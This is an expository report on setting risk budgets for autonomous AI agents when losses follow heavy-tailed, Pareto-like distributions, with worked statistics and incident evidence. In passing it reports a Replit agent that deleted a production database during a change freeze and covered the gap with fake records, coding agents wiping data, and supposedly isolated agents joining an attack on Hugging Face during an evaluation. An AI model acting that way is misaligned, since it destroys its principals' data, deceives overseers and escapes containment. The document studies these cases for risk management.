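# Risk budgets for autonomous AI agents when losses are heavy-tailed

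## Risk budgets and heavy-tailed losses

A risk budget is a limit that the operator of an AI agent sets, before deployment, on the loss the agent may cause over a stated period or number of actions. The idea comes from banking and insurance, where firms hold money against losses they cannot predict individually. It transfers easily to agents if the losses are all roughly similar in size. If a few losses are thousands of times larger than the rest, some of the usual single-number measures of risk become infinite, and others stay finite but are very hard to estimate. Which budgets are still meaningful then depends mostly on how quickly losses become rarer as they get larger.

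### Actions, losses and budgets

Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, use "AI agent" for a system built on a large language model that takes instructions in ordinary language, forms a plan and acts on it with little or no human oversight. It might place orders, move funds or modify software. Because much of what such a system computes, including its internal reasoning, has no effect on anything outside it, Chen (2026), in *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents*, counts only actions that change something external, such as a ledger, a database or a legal commitment, and that the agent cannot freely and instantly undo. Payments, refunds, database writes, sent emails and code deployments all qualify.

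The loss from an action is the money it costs the deployer and anyone else it harms, before any insurer pays. The deployer bears part of this directly. Trout and colleagues cite a coding agent from Replit that deleted a production database during a freeze on changes, then covered the gap with about 4,000 fake records. The rest is liability to other people, as when Air Canada's chatbot described a refund policy that did not exist and courts ordered the airline to honour it. Losses must also be measured against a baseline, since things might have gone badly anyway. Chen's baseline is a "safe default" that the contract fixes in advance, such as saving a draft instead of sending the email, and the price of an action reflects only the extra risk over that default.

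A harmful event is an action that causes a loss greater than zero. The aggregate loss is the sum of all losses over the horizon, which is the period or number of actions that the budget covers. Good outcomes elsewhere do not reduce the aggregate loss.

A budget needs a measure of the aggregate loss as well as a dollar figure. For example, it could limit the expected loss to $400,000 a year, or limit the chance of losing more than $1 million in a year to 1 percent. Emmer, Kratz and Tasche (2015), in *What is the best risk measure in practice?*, describe a risk measure as a rule that turns a distribution of possible losses into a single capital amount, which serves as a buffer against unexpected losses. Besides the mean and the variance, two such measures matter here. The quantile at confidence level p, which banks call value-at-risk, is the smallest amount x such that the aggregate loss is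 at most x with probability at least p. CVaR at level p, also called expected shortfall, is the average loss in the worst 1 − p share of outcomes.

Operators can also limit each action separately. *A Policy Algebra for Trust-Preserving Agentic AI Execution* (2026), a design for the software layer that runs an agent, caps the estimated risk of each action and also sets a cumulative budget, but that budget counts resource cost, not loss. In Chen's scheme, the agent starts with a fixed risk budget, and each executed action reduces it by a cautious estimate of that action's risk. If an action would exceed the remaining budget, the runtime blocks it, substitutes the safe default or asks a person.

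A risk limit on each action cannot replace a limit over the whole horizon, because risk accumulates across actions. A ceiling of $0.30 on the expected loss of each action allows an expected loss of $300,000 over a million actions. The probability of a large loss also grows with the number of actions. If each action independently has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a loss above $10,000, the chance of at least one such loss in a million actions is 1 − (1 − 0.000001)^1,000,000, or about 63 percent.

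### Why a deployer sets one

The oldest reason for setting a risk budget is solvency. To survive a bad year, a firm has to decide how bad a year to prepare for and hold a large enough reserve. Banks already do this for operational losses, which come from failed processes, people and systems. *Should the advanced measurement approach be replaced with the standardized measurement approach* (2016) describes how the Basel Committee, which writes the international capital rules for banks, estimated the 99.9 percent quantile of a bank's annual operational loss. This quantile is a risk budget with a one-year horizon.

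Liability and insurance are more immediate concerns for most deployers of agents. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (Xu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) points out that model providers often disclaim consequential damages, which leaves users with uncompensated losses. Deployers can't count on their existing insurance either. Trout and colleagues report that, as of March 2026, over 90 percent of insurers' exposure to agent risk was in "silent coverage", policies that neither mention the risk nor charge for it, and that insurers have begun to write exclusions. Even a policy that explicitly covers agent risk pays only the part of a loss between the deductible and the policy limit. The deployer bears the rest and needs an estimate of how large that could be.

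A risk budget can also let an agent act without review. Organisations usually require human sign-off so that someone remains accountable for a costly mistake. Xu and colleagues accept this for high-risk actions but argue that, as a default, it cancels out the gains from automation. They consider autonomy worth having when its expected benefit exceeds the insurance premium, the cost of controls and the remaining risk. A budget can turn that test into a standing permission for the agent to act alone while it stays within the limit. Chen (2026), in *Insuring Every Action*, contrasts this with the more common controls, which allow or deny an action by a fixed rule or audit it afterwards, without taking account of how much budget is left.

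### The tail index

"Heavy-tailed" has several meanings in statistics. Here it means that the tail follows a power law: for large x, the chance of a loss above x falls like x to the power −a. The exponent a is the tail index, and a smaller a means a heavier tail. The simplest case is the Pareto distribution, which has a minimum loss m and follows the power law exactly from there on:

P(X > x) = (m/x)^a, for x ≥ m.

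*Infinite-mean models in risk management* (Chen and Wang, 2024) gives the general form, in which a slowly varying factor, such as a logarithm, may multiply x^(−a). The exponent still governs the tail's behavior at large x.

Under a Pareto distribution, a loss ten times larger is always 10^a times rarer, whether the losses compared are $1,000 and $10,000 or $1 million and $10 million. Wierman, in *An Introduction to Heavy Tails for ML Researchers*, calls this scale invariance and notes that only the Pareto distribution has it exactly. Under an exponential distribution, the standard thin-tailed comparison, larger losses become increasingly rare relative to losses a tenth of their size.

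The mean and variance follow from the density, f(x) = a·m^a / x^(a+1). To get the mean, multiply by x and integrate from m up to some level T:

∫ x·f(x) dx = a·m^a · ∫ x^(−a) dx = a·m^a · (m^(1−a) − T^(1−a)) / (a − 1), for a ≠ 1.

As T grows, the term T^(1−a) shrinks to zero if a is above 1, and the mean is a·m/(a − 1). If a is below 1, the term grows without limit. If a is exactly 1, the integral is m·ln(T/m), which also grows without limit, though slowly. So the mean is infinite whenever a is 1 or less.

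The variance depends on the mean of X², which puts one more power of x under the integral:

∫ x²·f(x) dx = a·m^a · ∫ x^(1−a) dx.

By the same reasoning this settles only if a is above 2, where it equals a·m²/(a − 2). At a = 2 it grows like a logarithm again. The variance is therefore infinite whenever a is 2 or less. (When the mean is infinite as well, there is no finite centre to measure the spread from, and the variance counts as infinite by convention.)

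The mean and variance are both finite when a is above 2. When a is above 1 but no greater than 2, the mean is finite but the variance is infinite. When a is 1 or less, both are infinite.

Any finite list of losses has a finite sample variance, even when the underlying variance is infinite, but Chen and Wang explain that the sample variance may then fail to settle as data accumulate. With a = 1.5 and a minimum loss of $100, losses up to $10,000 contribute 270,000 to the mean of X² (in squared dollars), losses up to $1 million contribute about 3 million, and losses up to $100 million about 30 million. Each hundredfold increase in the upper limit multiplies the contribution by roughly ten. Every real loss has an upper bound, but an estimate made from losses far below that bound behaves as if there were none.

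### A running example

In this example, an agent takes 1,000,000 actions a year. Each action has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a harmful event, independently of the others, so there are about 1,000 harmful events a year. The losses from these events are independent of one another and of the number of events, and they follow a Pareto distribution with a minimum of $100 and a tail index of 1.5. We are only assuming that a real agent's losses look like this.

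The mean loss per harmful event is 1.5 × $100 / 0.5 = $300. *Calculation of aggregate loss distributions* (Shevchenko, 2010) gives the expected aggregate loss as the expected number of events times the mean loss per event. Here that is 1,000 × $300 = $300,000 a year, or $0.30 per action, but the variance of the annual loss is infinite.

The table shows how much of the mean loss comes from large losses. Its figures are original calculations from the Pareto formula, under the assumptions just listed. The last column uses the formula (m/x)^(a−1) for the share of the mean that comes from losses above x.

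| Loss size | Chance that a harmful event exceeds it | Expected events above it per year | Share of the expected annual loss from events above it |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 3.2% | 32 | 32% |
| $10,000 | 0.1% | 1 | 10% |
| $100,000 | 0.003% | 0.03 (one in 32 years) | 3.2% |
| $1,000,000 | 0.0001% | 0.001 (one in 1,000 years) | 1% |

Half of all harmful events cost less than $159, but a tenth of the expected loss comes from events above $10,000, which happen about once a year. The action that sounded safe enough above has a one-in-a-million chance of causing such an event, because about 1 in 1,000 actions causes harm and about 1 in 1,000 harmful events costs more than $10,000.

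### The single large loss

When independent losses have power-law tails, there is a simple rule for very bad totals. The chance that a sum of N losses exceeds a high level x is about N times the chance that one loss does:

P(X₁ + … + X_N > x) ≈ N · P(X > x), for large x.

The right-hand side is also very nearly the chance that the largest of the N losses exceeds x. The sum and the maximum therefore have the same tail, so a huge total usually comes from one huge loss. *The Single Big Jump Principle in Physical Modelling* (2018) shows this agreement in simulations of power-law variables.

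If two independent losses add up to more than x but neither is close to x, both must be a sizeable fraction of x. The probability of that falls like x^(−2a). The probability that one loss exceeds x by itself falls only like x^(−a), so for large x, a total above x is far more likely to come from one very large loss than from two moderate ones.

Probabilists call this the principle of a single big jump, and Nair, Wierman and Zwart call it the catastrophe principle in *Catastrophes, Conspiracies, and Subexponential Distributions* (2022). Distributions that obey it are called subexponential. *Essays on regular variations in classical and free setup* (2011) shows that this class includes every distribution with a power-law tail. An agent's number of harmful events is random, and Shevchenko gives a version of the principle for this case that replaces N with the expected number of events. This version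 covers the binomial count in the running example.

The rule requires x to be high compared with the total of the ordinary losses. In the running example that total is about $300,000, so one extra loss of about $300,000 is enough to bring the year to $600,000, double the expected loss. *Percentiles of sums of heavy-tailed random variables* (2012) reviews a correction that adds the mean to the single-loss estimate of a quantile. With this correction, the chance of such a year is about 1,000 × (100/300,000)^1.5 = 0.0061, or one year in 160. The uncorrected rule gives 0.0022, which is too low by a factor of almost three (both figures are original calculations).

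When losses are thin-tailed, a bad total usually comes from many moderately large losses rather than one huge loss. Wierman illustrates the difference with an imagined poll of 50 students. If their heights add up to an unusually large number, many of them are probably a little over six feet tall. If their Instagram followers add up to 1,025,000, one of them is probably a celebrity. He calls the first pattern a conspiracy and the second a catastrophe.

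The same contrast appears if the running example keeps its 1,000 events and $300 mean loss but has exponential losses. The annual total then has a standard deviation of only about $13,400, and a Chernoff bound puts the chance of reaching $600,000 below 10^(−74). If the total did reach $600,000, the most likely cause would be a year with about 41 percent more harmful events than usual, each costing about 41 percent more on average (again original calculations). An operator watching monthly totals would see such a year coming, whereas with Pareto losses the months before the large loss look like any others.

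These results assume that losses are independent. *On Sums of Conditionally Independent Subexponential Random Variables* (2008) gives the extreme case of two losses that are always equal, where the principle fails. Their sum exceeds x when each exceeds x/2, which for Pareto losses is 2^a times as likely as one loss exceeding x, rather than twice as likely. With a = 1.5, the factor is 2.8. For ten identical losses, it is 32 instead of 10. Agents that run on the same model can share the same defect, and Trout and colleagues estimate that over 80 percent of deployments use models from three providers, so the running example is optimistic in assuming independence.

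## Evidence on the losses AI agents cause

The running example assumes a tail index of 1.5, but nobody has measured the real figure for AI agents. The best data would be closed claims, which an insurer has settled and whose final cost is therefore known. Xu and colleagues write that "closed AI-agent claim histories do not yet exist", and they instead used a simulated portfolio, logs of real coding agents and a database of 10,037 ordinary security incidents. Infinite variance in agent losses is therefore a hypothesis, and the evidence for it is indirect, coming from public incident reports, fields with longer loss records, and the ways in which agents do damage.

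*R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, recommends a tail measure such as CVaR only where a defensible loss distribution exists, and stress scenarios otherwise. Few deployers of agents could produce such a distribution today.

### Incident rates and the largest losses

Trout and colleagues tried to measure AI incidents relative to usage, much as road deaths are measured per mile driven. Their incident index averages four series: reports in the public AI Incident Database, disclosures by OpenAI, disclosures by Anthropic, and lawsuits over generative AI. Their usage index combines user numbers, messages sent, text processed and business spending on the leading models. From 2023 to 2025, the incident index grew by about 100 percent a year and the usage index by about 350 percent a year, so incidents per unit of usage fell by about 80 percent over the whole period. The fall was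 still at least 69 percent when any single series was left out.

Trout and colleagues acknowledge that this ratio is weak evidence. They have only three annual data points. The incident index mixes real harm with misuse that the companies blocked and unproven allegations in lawsuits. Most of the usage series track consumers, but agents mostly work inside firms, which have good reasons not to disclose their failures. The ratio also does not measure the size of the losses.

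That last gap matters most for a risk budget, because large losses can become more frequent even as harmful events become rarer. If the rate of harmful events in the running example fell by 80 percent and the tail index fell from 1.5 to 1.3, losses above $1 million would become about 26 percent more frequent (an original calculation).

Trout and colleagues argue from a series of cases that the largest losses appear to be rising. They start with the Air Canada refund, which cost the airline $482 plus legal expenses, according to *When AI Fails, What Works?* (2026). By 2025, Wolf River Electric, a Minnesota solar company, was suing Google over false statements by Google's AI search feature that had allegedly cost the company contracts worth tens of millions of dollars. Trout and colleagues expect that some of the pending wrongful-death suits could each settle for millions or tens of millions.

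A rising maximum is weak evidence of a thickening tail, though, because the largest loss tends to grow with the number of losses even if the distribution stays the same. For Pareto losses with tail exponent a, the typical maximum of n losses grows like n^(1/a). If a = 1.5 and the number of harmful events doubles each year, the typical maximum grows by a factor of 2^(1/1.5), or about 59 percent a year (again an original calculation). The increase from a refund to tens of millions is far larger. But these are cases that drew attention, the largest amounts are claims or forecasts, and a search feature that misdescribes a company is not really an agent taking an action.

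Trout and colleagues write that the loss distribution for agents "could become heavy-tailed" if little effort goes into controlling tail risks. This warning about future losses does not establish whether losses are heavy-tailed now.

### Public incident collections

For *The Agent Incident Registry*, a catalogue of AI agent failures, Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026) searched 17 kinds of source, including security advisories and court records. After merging duplicates, they had 487 records from 2022 to 2026. In 336 of these, a generative AI system itself took the action. Of those 336, 81 (24 percent) involved realized harm, meaning that a real party suffered a real consequence.

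The 24 percent figure mostly reflects how the failures came to light, so it is not a reliable estimate of the chance that an agent's failure does damage. Across the full catalogue, real harm occurred in 179 of the 202 records that describe attacks in the wild or failures without an attacker, but in only 5 of the 285 records that come from researchers demonstrating or reporting a weakness. If researchers published twice as many demonstrations next year, the share would drop even if agents were no safer. The share also depends on a few prolific sources. It rose from 24 to 40 percent when Kumar and colleagues removed the ten largest.

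*R-BED* calls for every rate to be reported with its denominator. For a risk budget, the denominator is the number of actions, including uneventful ones, but the registry has no count of actions or deployments. Estimating a tail index requires the size of each loss in money, and Kumar and colleagues left their financial-loss field out of the analysis because too few records had a usable entry. They also count a campaign with many victims as one record, so even the number of records per year would understate the large events.

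Broader collections contain more cases, but most of them have little to do with agents. According to Voice&Data's *What ChatGPT's presence in AI incident reports signals for safety*, 179 of the 346 incidents that the AI Incident Database recorded for 2025 were deepfakes, in which a person uses AI to impersonate someone. Sellers (2026), in *Deepfakes and copyright suits are writing AI's first loss history*, reports on a study of 713 incidents and 249 lawsuits in which the companies that deploy AI "barely register". A single irrelevant case can also dominate the losses in a sample like this. Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement, which Mondaq's *AI Litigation Roundup* calls the largest in US history, arose from downloading and keeping pirated books, not from an agent's actions.

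Lawsuits produce dollar amounts, but they are a selected sample. *Visible to the Court* (2026) compares recorded AI incidents with US federal court opinions. About 26 percent of the incidents concerned the safety, failures and limitations of AI systems, the category where most agent errors would belong. The court opinions had no corresponding category.

Underreporting probably biases estimates of the tail index, because it is unlikely to affect small and large losses equally. If true losses have tail index a, and the chance that a loss of size x becomes public rises in proportion to x^c over some range, then the density of all losses falls like x^(−a−1) and the density of published losses falls like x^(−a−1+c). The published losses therefore appear to have a tail index of a − c over that range. With a = 2.5 and c = 1, losses with a finite variance would appear to have an index of 1.5, which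 implies infinite variance (an original calculation). Confidential settlements have the opposite effect because they hide some of the largest losses, and nobody knows which sizes are missing overall. *The Watchtower Imperative* (2026) cites 149 documented incidents in 2023, 233 in 2024 and 362 in 2025, and calls these severe underestimates because companies have commercial reasons for silence and the law requires reports only above a high threshold.

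### Data breaches and bank losses

Other fields have longer records. Data breaches are the most similar to agent failures, since they also happen inside software with access to a lot of valuable data. Maillart and Sornette analysed 956 losses of personal data between 2000 and November 2008, mainly in the United States, in *Heavy-Tailed Distribution of Cyber-Risks* (2008). The sizes of losses above about 70,000 stolen identities followed a power law with a tail index of 0.7 ± 0.1. The distribution had the same shape before and after July 2006, when the number of incidents stopped rising, and they found no significant difference between companies, universities, government agencies and medical institutions.

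Wheatley, Maillart and Sornette (2015), in *The Extreme Risk of Personal Data Breaches & The Erosion of Privacy*, analyzed 619 breaches of more than 50,000 records each, from January 2007 to April 2015. Breaches of that size made up less than a tenth of all events but over 99 percent of the stolen records. The estimated tail index fell from 0.57 in 2007 to 0.37 in 2015. A pure power law with either index would have infinite mean and variance.

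But Wheatley and colleagues also found that breach sizes have a maximum. The largest breaches cluster just below it, at a level they estimate at about 200 million records and rising. With a maximum, every moment is finite. In their simplest version, with a constant index of 0.47 and a maximum of 152 million records, the mean large breach is 3.1 million records and the standard deviation is 13 million. Doubling the maximum, with everything else unchanged, raises the mean by 44 percent and the standard deviation by 71 percent (original calculations from their formula), so an analyst who misjudges the maximum gets a variance that is finite but badly wrong.

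In *Hype and Heavy Tails*, Edwards, Hofmeyr and Forrest (2016) found that the sizes of about 2,250 breaches from a public US list fit a lognormal distribution rather than a power law. In a lognormal distribution, the logarithm of the size follows a bell curve. Such a distribution can produce enormous losses, but its variance is always finite. They also found that breaches did not grow in size or frequency over the decade, and they attributed the apparent increase to a few huge breaches that happened by chance.

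The studies disagree partly because Edwards and colleagues modelled breaches of all sizes, while the other two studies modelled only large ones. At any given size x, a lognormal density falls as fast as a power law with a tail index of (ln x − μ)/σ², where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the logarithm. With σ = 3, this index rises by only about 0.26 for each tenfold increase in size (an original calculation), so the lognormal and power-law models are hard to tell apart over a modest range. They diverge at larger sizes, but losses large enough to distinguish them have hardly ever happened.

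All three studies count records, whereas a risk budget counts money. If the cost of a breach is proportional to the number of records, the tail index carries over unchanged. If cost grows more slowly, like the number of records to the power k, then a cost above c requires more than a constant times c^(1/k) records, and the tail index of the cost is a/k. With a = 0.7 and k = 0.5 it is 1.4, which makes the mean finite and leaves the variance infinite. The variance of the cost becomes finite only if k is below 0.35, meaning that a breach with ten times as many records costs less than 2.3 times as much. (These are original results, which assume that the number of records alone determines the cost and that the power law has no ceiling.)

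Moscadelli (2004), in the Bank of Italy working paper *The Modelling of Operational Risk*, analysed roughly 47,000 operational losses that 89 banks had reported to the Basel Committee. He fitted the tail separately for eight lines of business. The estimated tail indices ranged from about 0.7 to 1.2, and six of the eight were below 1. Taken literally, these estimates imply infinite variance for every line of business and an infinite mean for six of them. Nešlehová, Embrechts and Chavez-Demoulin (2006), in *Infinite-Mean Models and the LDA for Operational Risk*, urged caution about such readings because a small number of losses of a different kind can drive the estimate for a whole sample.

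Agents handle the same kinds of assets that these losses came from, chiefly databases, accounts and payments, so a tail index below 2 is plausible for agents too. The 1.5 in the running example gives a thinner tail than any of the power-law estimates above. The comparison is loose, though, because most large breaches and bank frauds involve a person who wanted the money or the data, while an agent that misreads an instruction has no reason to look for the most valuable target.

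### How an agent could produce a heavy tail

Maillart and Sornette propose an explanation for the power law in data-breach losses. In their data, the largest possible loss grows like S^1.3, where S is the number of employees in the organisation. Organisation sizes follow Zipf's law, so the share of organisations larger than S falls like 1/S. A loss above V can occur only where S^1.3 exceeds roughly V, and the share of such organisations falls like V^(−1/1.3), or V^(−0.77). Organisation size alone therefore gives an index of 0.77, close to the observed 0.7. They infer that once intruders are inside an organisation, taking many identities is hardly more difficult than taking a few.

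When an agent has wide permissions, the size of a loss depends much less on the size of the mistake than on the value of whatever the agent can reach, which differs enormously between deployments. The same short command can delete a database with ten customer records or ten million. If the Replit agent had deleted a test copy instead of the live database, the loss would have been close to nothing.

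This explanation applies to losses pooled across many organisations. A single organisation can lose at most the value of what its agent can reach, plus any liability to outsiders. An organisation with modest assets that gives its agent narrow permissions may therefore face losses with a much thinner tail than the pooled data.

Xu and colleagues list irreversible actions by coding agents, which wiped home directories or destroyed business data with a single command. Backups and refunds make losses less frequent, but they do not necessarily make the tail thinner. If an operator can fully reverse 90 percent of harmful events, whatever their size, the chance of a loss above any given level falls by 90 percent but the tail index does not change. The index rises only if recovery works better for large losses than for small ones. Often it works worse, since a bank may easily recall one mistaken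 payment but struggle to recall ten thousand that have already moved on to other accounts.

Errors that spread can generate a power law even when every deployment is the same size. Suppose that the damage starts at m and grows at a constant rate g, and that somebody stops it after a time T. If the chance of stopping it in the next minute is always the same, T has an exponential distribution with some average 1/d. The loss is X = m·e^(gT), and

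P(X > x) = P(T > ln(x/m)/g) = (m/x)^(d/g).

This is a Pareto distribution with tail index d/g, the rate of detection divided by the rate of growth. If damage doubles every hour, as when an agent writes a faulty record and other programs copy it, an average detection time of 58 minutes gives the running example's index of 1.5. The variance is infinite if the average detection time is 43 minutes or longer, and the mean is infinite from 87 minutes (original calculations). Faster detection raises the index, which makes very large losses rarer, so monitoring is more valuable here than its effect on the average small error would suggest.

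The weak point of this model is its assumption that the chance of detection stays constant. Large damage is usually easier to notice than small damage, and errors can spread only until nothing is left to corrupt, so in practice both effects should thin or cut off the far tail. If the damage grows by a fixed amount each hour rather than a fixed percentage, the loss is m plus a multiple of T and its tail is exponential. Losses from an agent that issues wrong refunds one at a time have this thinner tail. Errors can also spread from agent to agent. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in August 2026 that hundreds of supposedly isolated OpenAI agents had joined in an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a security evaluation the month before.

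Trout and colleagues describe single points of failure, such as a model that many agents share, as "textbook conditions for heavy-tailed loss distributions". *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026) contains a simple model of a related case, in which several firms rely on one software service and all lose income if an agent disrupts it. Incidents arrive at random, and each has a fixed chance of affecting every firm. With an average of ten incidents a year and a 1 percent chance for each, the probability of at least one shared loss in a year is 1 − e^(−0.1), or 9.5 percent. Doubling the number of incidents raises it to 18 percent.

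A shared defect does not by itself make the variance of losses infinite. If it hits 1,000 similar deployments, the total loss is about 1,000 times the usual loss from one, which is severe but bounded. The losses would follow a power law only if the number of deployments hit did too. That is conceivable in a market with a few dominant providers and many small ones, but it remains a conjecture.

### Uncertain parameters

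Even if an agent's losses are thin-tailed, its operator may have to plan as though they were heavy-tailed. The operator has to estimate the average loss from a few events, and accounting for the uncertainty in that estimate gives the predicted losses a heavier tail.

The exponential distribution shows this exactly. Suppose that losses are exponential with an unknown average, and that the operator has seen n of them, adding up to S. If the operator starts with no view about the scale of the losses (formally, a prior proportional to 1/λ for the rate λ), then after seeing the data the operator's beliefs about λ follow a gamma distribution with shape n and rate S. Averaging the exponential tail e^(−λx) over those beliefs gives the chance that the next loss exceeds x:

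P(next loss > x) = (1 + x/S)^(−n).

For large x this falls like x^(−n), so the prediction has a power-law tail whose index equals the number of losses observed. The predictive mean is infinite after one loss, and the predictive variance is still infinite after two. The table gives original calculations from this formula.

| Losses observed | Tail index of the prediction | Chance that the next loss exceeds 10 times the observed average | Chance that it exceeds 100 times the observed average |
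|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1 in 36 | 1 in 2,601 |
| 10 | 10 | 1 in 1,024 | 1 in 26 billion |
| 100 | 100 | 1 in 13,781 | 1 in 10^30 |
| Average known exactly | none (exponential) | 1 in 22,026 | 1 in 10^43 |

The effect fades quickly as data accumulate, provided that the losses are exponentially distributed. It also differs from a heavy tail in the losses themselves, because all of the agent's future losses share the same unknown average. If the operator has underestimated that average, expected losses will be higher than planned every month, and the error will not average out over a longer horizon.

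A rate that actually changes over time has a related effect. In simulations for *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026), letting an agent's rate of harmful actions fluctuate around its average slightly reduced the chance of at least one harmful action, from 0.423 to 0.412, but made the tail of cumulative harm heavier. Harmful actions then cluster in bad periods, leaving more periods with none.

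The number of relevant observations for AI agents may stay small. Trout and colleagues point out that the length of task an agent can complete alone doubles roughly every four months, and that new uses and vulnerabilities appear about as fast. Last year's losses therefore came from a different system with different permissions, and an operator who discards them is left with a small sample, like those near the top of the table.

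## Budgets set on the mean or the variance

An operator can calculate the mean and variance of losses from any list of past incidents. The variance matters to whoever funds the losses, because more variable losses usually require a larger reserve even when the expected loss is the same. But when the tail index a is 2 or less, the true variance is not finite, so a budget cannot limit it, even though the variance calculated from past incidents is always finite. A budget on the mean still makes sense if a is above 1, although checking it takes far more data than most operators will have.

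### The sample variance keeps growing

Among n Pareto losses with minimum m, the largest is typically about m·n^(1/a), because one loss in n exceeds that level. The sample variance is the average squared distance from the sample mean, so the largest loss alone adds about

(m·n^(1/a))² / n = m²·n^(2/a − 1).

When a is below 2, the exponent is positive, so this contribution grows with n. The squared losses follow a power law with index a/2, which is below 1, so their sum is of the same order as its largest term. The whole sample variance therefore also grows like n^(2/a − 1).

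In the running example a is 1.5, so the exponent is 1/3. With 1,000 harmful events, the typical largest loss is $10,000 and adds 100,000 squared dollars to the sample variance. With 1,000,000 events, the typical largest loss is $1 million and adds 1,000,000 squared dollars. A thousand times as much data raises the variance estimate about tenfold, although the agent has not changed.

Suppose an operator limits the standard deviation of the loss per harmful event to $1,000. The standard deviation of one agent's events over a year would be within the limit in nearly four years out of five. If the operator instead pooled the logs of 1,000 identical agents, the standard deviation would typically be about $2,200 and would almost certainly exceed the limit (original calculations from the limiting distribution of the sum of squares). The operator can therefore pass or fail the same agent by choosing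 how much data to use.

The sample variance also grows unevenly. It jumps after a large loss, then drifts down as ordinary losses dilute the effect. An operator who plots it each month could see years of apparent improvement before the next jump.

A stable relationship between the sample mean and the sample variance is not evidence that the population mean or variance is finite. Cohen, Davis and Samorodnitsky (2022), in *COVID-19 cases and deaths in the United States follow Taylor's law*, studied cumulative counts by county on 15 monthly dates. The lowest 99 percent of counts were roughly lognormal, but the top 1 percent fitted a Pareto distribution with a finite mean and an infinite variance. Yet on almost every date, each state's sample variance was close to proportional to the square of its sample mean. This is an instance of Taylor's law, under which the variance is proportional to a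 power of the mean. Cheng, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Taylor's Law for Dependent and Heterogeneous Heavy-Tailed Data*, extend the study of the law to data whose mean is also infinite.

L-moments offer a better measure of spread than the variance. They are averages built from ranked data, and all of them are finite whenever the mean is. *When Heavy Tails Disrupt Statistical Inference*, a 2025 overview for practising statisticians, recommends them. The second L-moment is half the expected gap between two randomly chosen losses. For a Pareto distribution it equals the mean divided by 2a − 1, which is $150 in the running example. A budget could limit this figure, but the figure mostly describes ordinary variation between losses, and limiting it would not limit how often a very large loss occurs.

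### Limits that depend on a standard deviation

Chebyshev's inequality is the usual way to turn a variance into a guarantee. For any distribution with standard deviation σ, the chance of landing k or more standard deviations from the mean is at most 1/k². If σ is infinite, the inequality gives no bound. In practice an operator would use the sample standard deviation, which is always available, and get a number that looks like a bound but isn't one.

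In a typical year of the running example, the sample standard deviation of a single loss is about $600. Because the number of events is also random, the operator would estimate the standard deviation of the annual loss as about √(1,000 × (600² + 300²)), or $21,000. The table compares three estimates of the chance that the annual loss exceeds $300,000 by more than k of these standard deviations. The last column is an original calculation using the mean-corrected single-loss rule, with a small adjustment in the first row.

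| k | Limit on the annual loss | Chance if losses were normal | Chebyshev figure (1/k²) | Chance in the running example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | $364,000 | 0.13% | 11% | 6% |
| 10 | $512,000 | below 10^(−22) | 1% | 1% |
| 30 | $936,000 | effectively zero | 0.11% | 0.2% |
| 100 | $2.4 million | effectively zero | 0.01% | 0.03% |

The normal approximation is already wrong at three standard deviations, where breaches come about once in 17 years instead of once in 740. The Chebyshev figure happens to hold at k = 3 but fails at larger k, because the true chance of a breach falls like k^(−1.5) while the supposed bound falls faster, like k^(−2). Adding more standard deviations to the limit makes a breach less likely but makes the claimed confidence less accurate.

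The normal column fails because the central limit theorem, which makes large sums look bell-shaped, requires a finite variance. Chen and Wang explain that sums of the usual heavy-tailed losses approach a stable distribution instead. (Stable distributions keep their shape when independent copies are added together, and the normal distribution is the special case with index 2.)

The same change undermines the square-root-of-time rule, which risk managers use to extend a short-term figure to a longer period. When the variance is finite, the spread of the total around its mean grows like the square root of time. The spread of a stable process with index a grows like time to the power 1/a. *On the density of the supremum of a stable process* (2011) uses this property to reduce every horizon to a single one. For a move from a month to a year, the rule multiplies the spread by √12, or about 3.5.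 With a = 1.5, the right factor is 12^(2/3), or about 5.2, so an operator who follows the rule sets the annual allowance about a third too low.

Pooling losses across many agents also helps less. If 100 independent agents share their losses equally, the spread of each share falls to a tenth under a finite variance, but only to about a fifth when a is 1.5. When a is 1 or less, pooling increases the risk. Chen and Wang review a proof that, for independent Pareto losses with tails this heavy, a share of the pool is more likely to exceed any given level than a single loss of the same total exposure is.

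Formulas that contain a variance are still valid when a contract limits each loss. Xu and colleagues model insured agents that share a failure, such as a faulty model update, with probability q. As the number of agents grows, the variance of the average claim approaches q(1 − q) times the squared difference between the expected claim with the shared failure and without it. Every term is finite because each claim has a policy limit. The deployer still bears any loss above that limit, and the formula would fail for this excess when a ≤ 2.

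### How fast the sample mean converges

For a above 1 the mean is finite, and the law of large numbers guarantees that the sample mean approaches it. This holds whether or not the variance is finite. The speed is a different matter. The sum of n losses typically misses its expected value by an amount proportional to n^(1/a), the size of the largest loss. Dividing by n gives the error of the sample mean:

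error ∝ n^(1/a) / n = n^(−(1 − 1/a)).

An operator therefore needs 10^(a/(a − 1)) times as much data to cut the error by a factor of ten. That is 1,000 times as much at a = 1.5 and 1,000,000 times at a = 1.2, compared with 100 times when the variance is finite.

The errors are also lopsided. In large samples, the error of the sample mean, suitably scaled, follows a stable distribution Z that is skewed as far as possible towards large values, because only the upper tail is heavy. *The argmin process of random walks, Brownian motion and Lévy processes*, a 2016 paper on random processes, quotes a formula by the mathematician Vladimir Zolotarev for the chance that such a variable is positive, where β is the skewness:

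P(Z > 0) = 1/2 + arctan(β·tan(πa/2)) / (πa).

Here β is 1. For a between 1 and 2, the angle πa/2 lies between π/2 and π, so the arctangent returns πa/2 − π, and the formula becomes

P(Z > 0) = 1/2 + 1/2 − 1/a = 1 − 1/a.

The sample mean therefore falls below the true mean with probability 1/a, which is two thirds at a = 1.5 and five sixths at a = 1.2. The table also shows the size of the shortfall, calculated for this report assuming Pareto losses with a minimum of $100.

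| Tail index | True mean loss | Share of sample means below it | Median sample mean, 1,000 events | Median sample mean, 1,000,000 events |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | $300 | 2/3 | $286 | $299 |
| 1.2 | $600 | 5/6 | $460 | $557 |

At a = 1.5, the typical shortfall after a year is about 5 percent, which most operators could accept. At a = 1.2, it is more than 20 percent, because so much of the mean comes from losses that a year of data rarely contains. Losses above $1 million make up 16 percent of that mean, but with 1,000 harmful events a year, they occur about once in 63 years. An operator who sets a budget from past averages will usually set it below the true expected loss and still see the agent stay within it.

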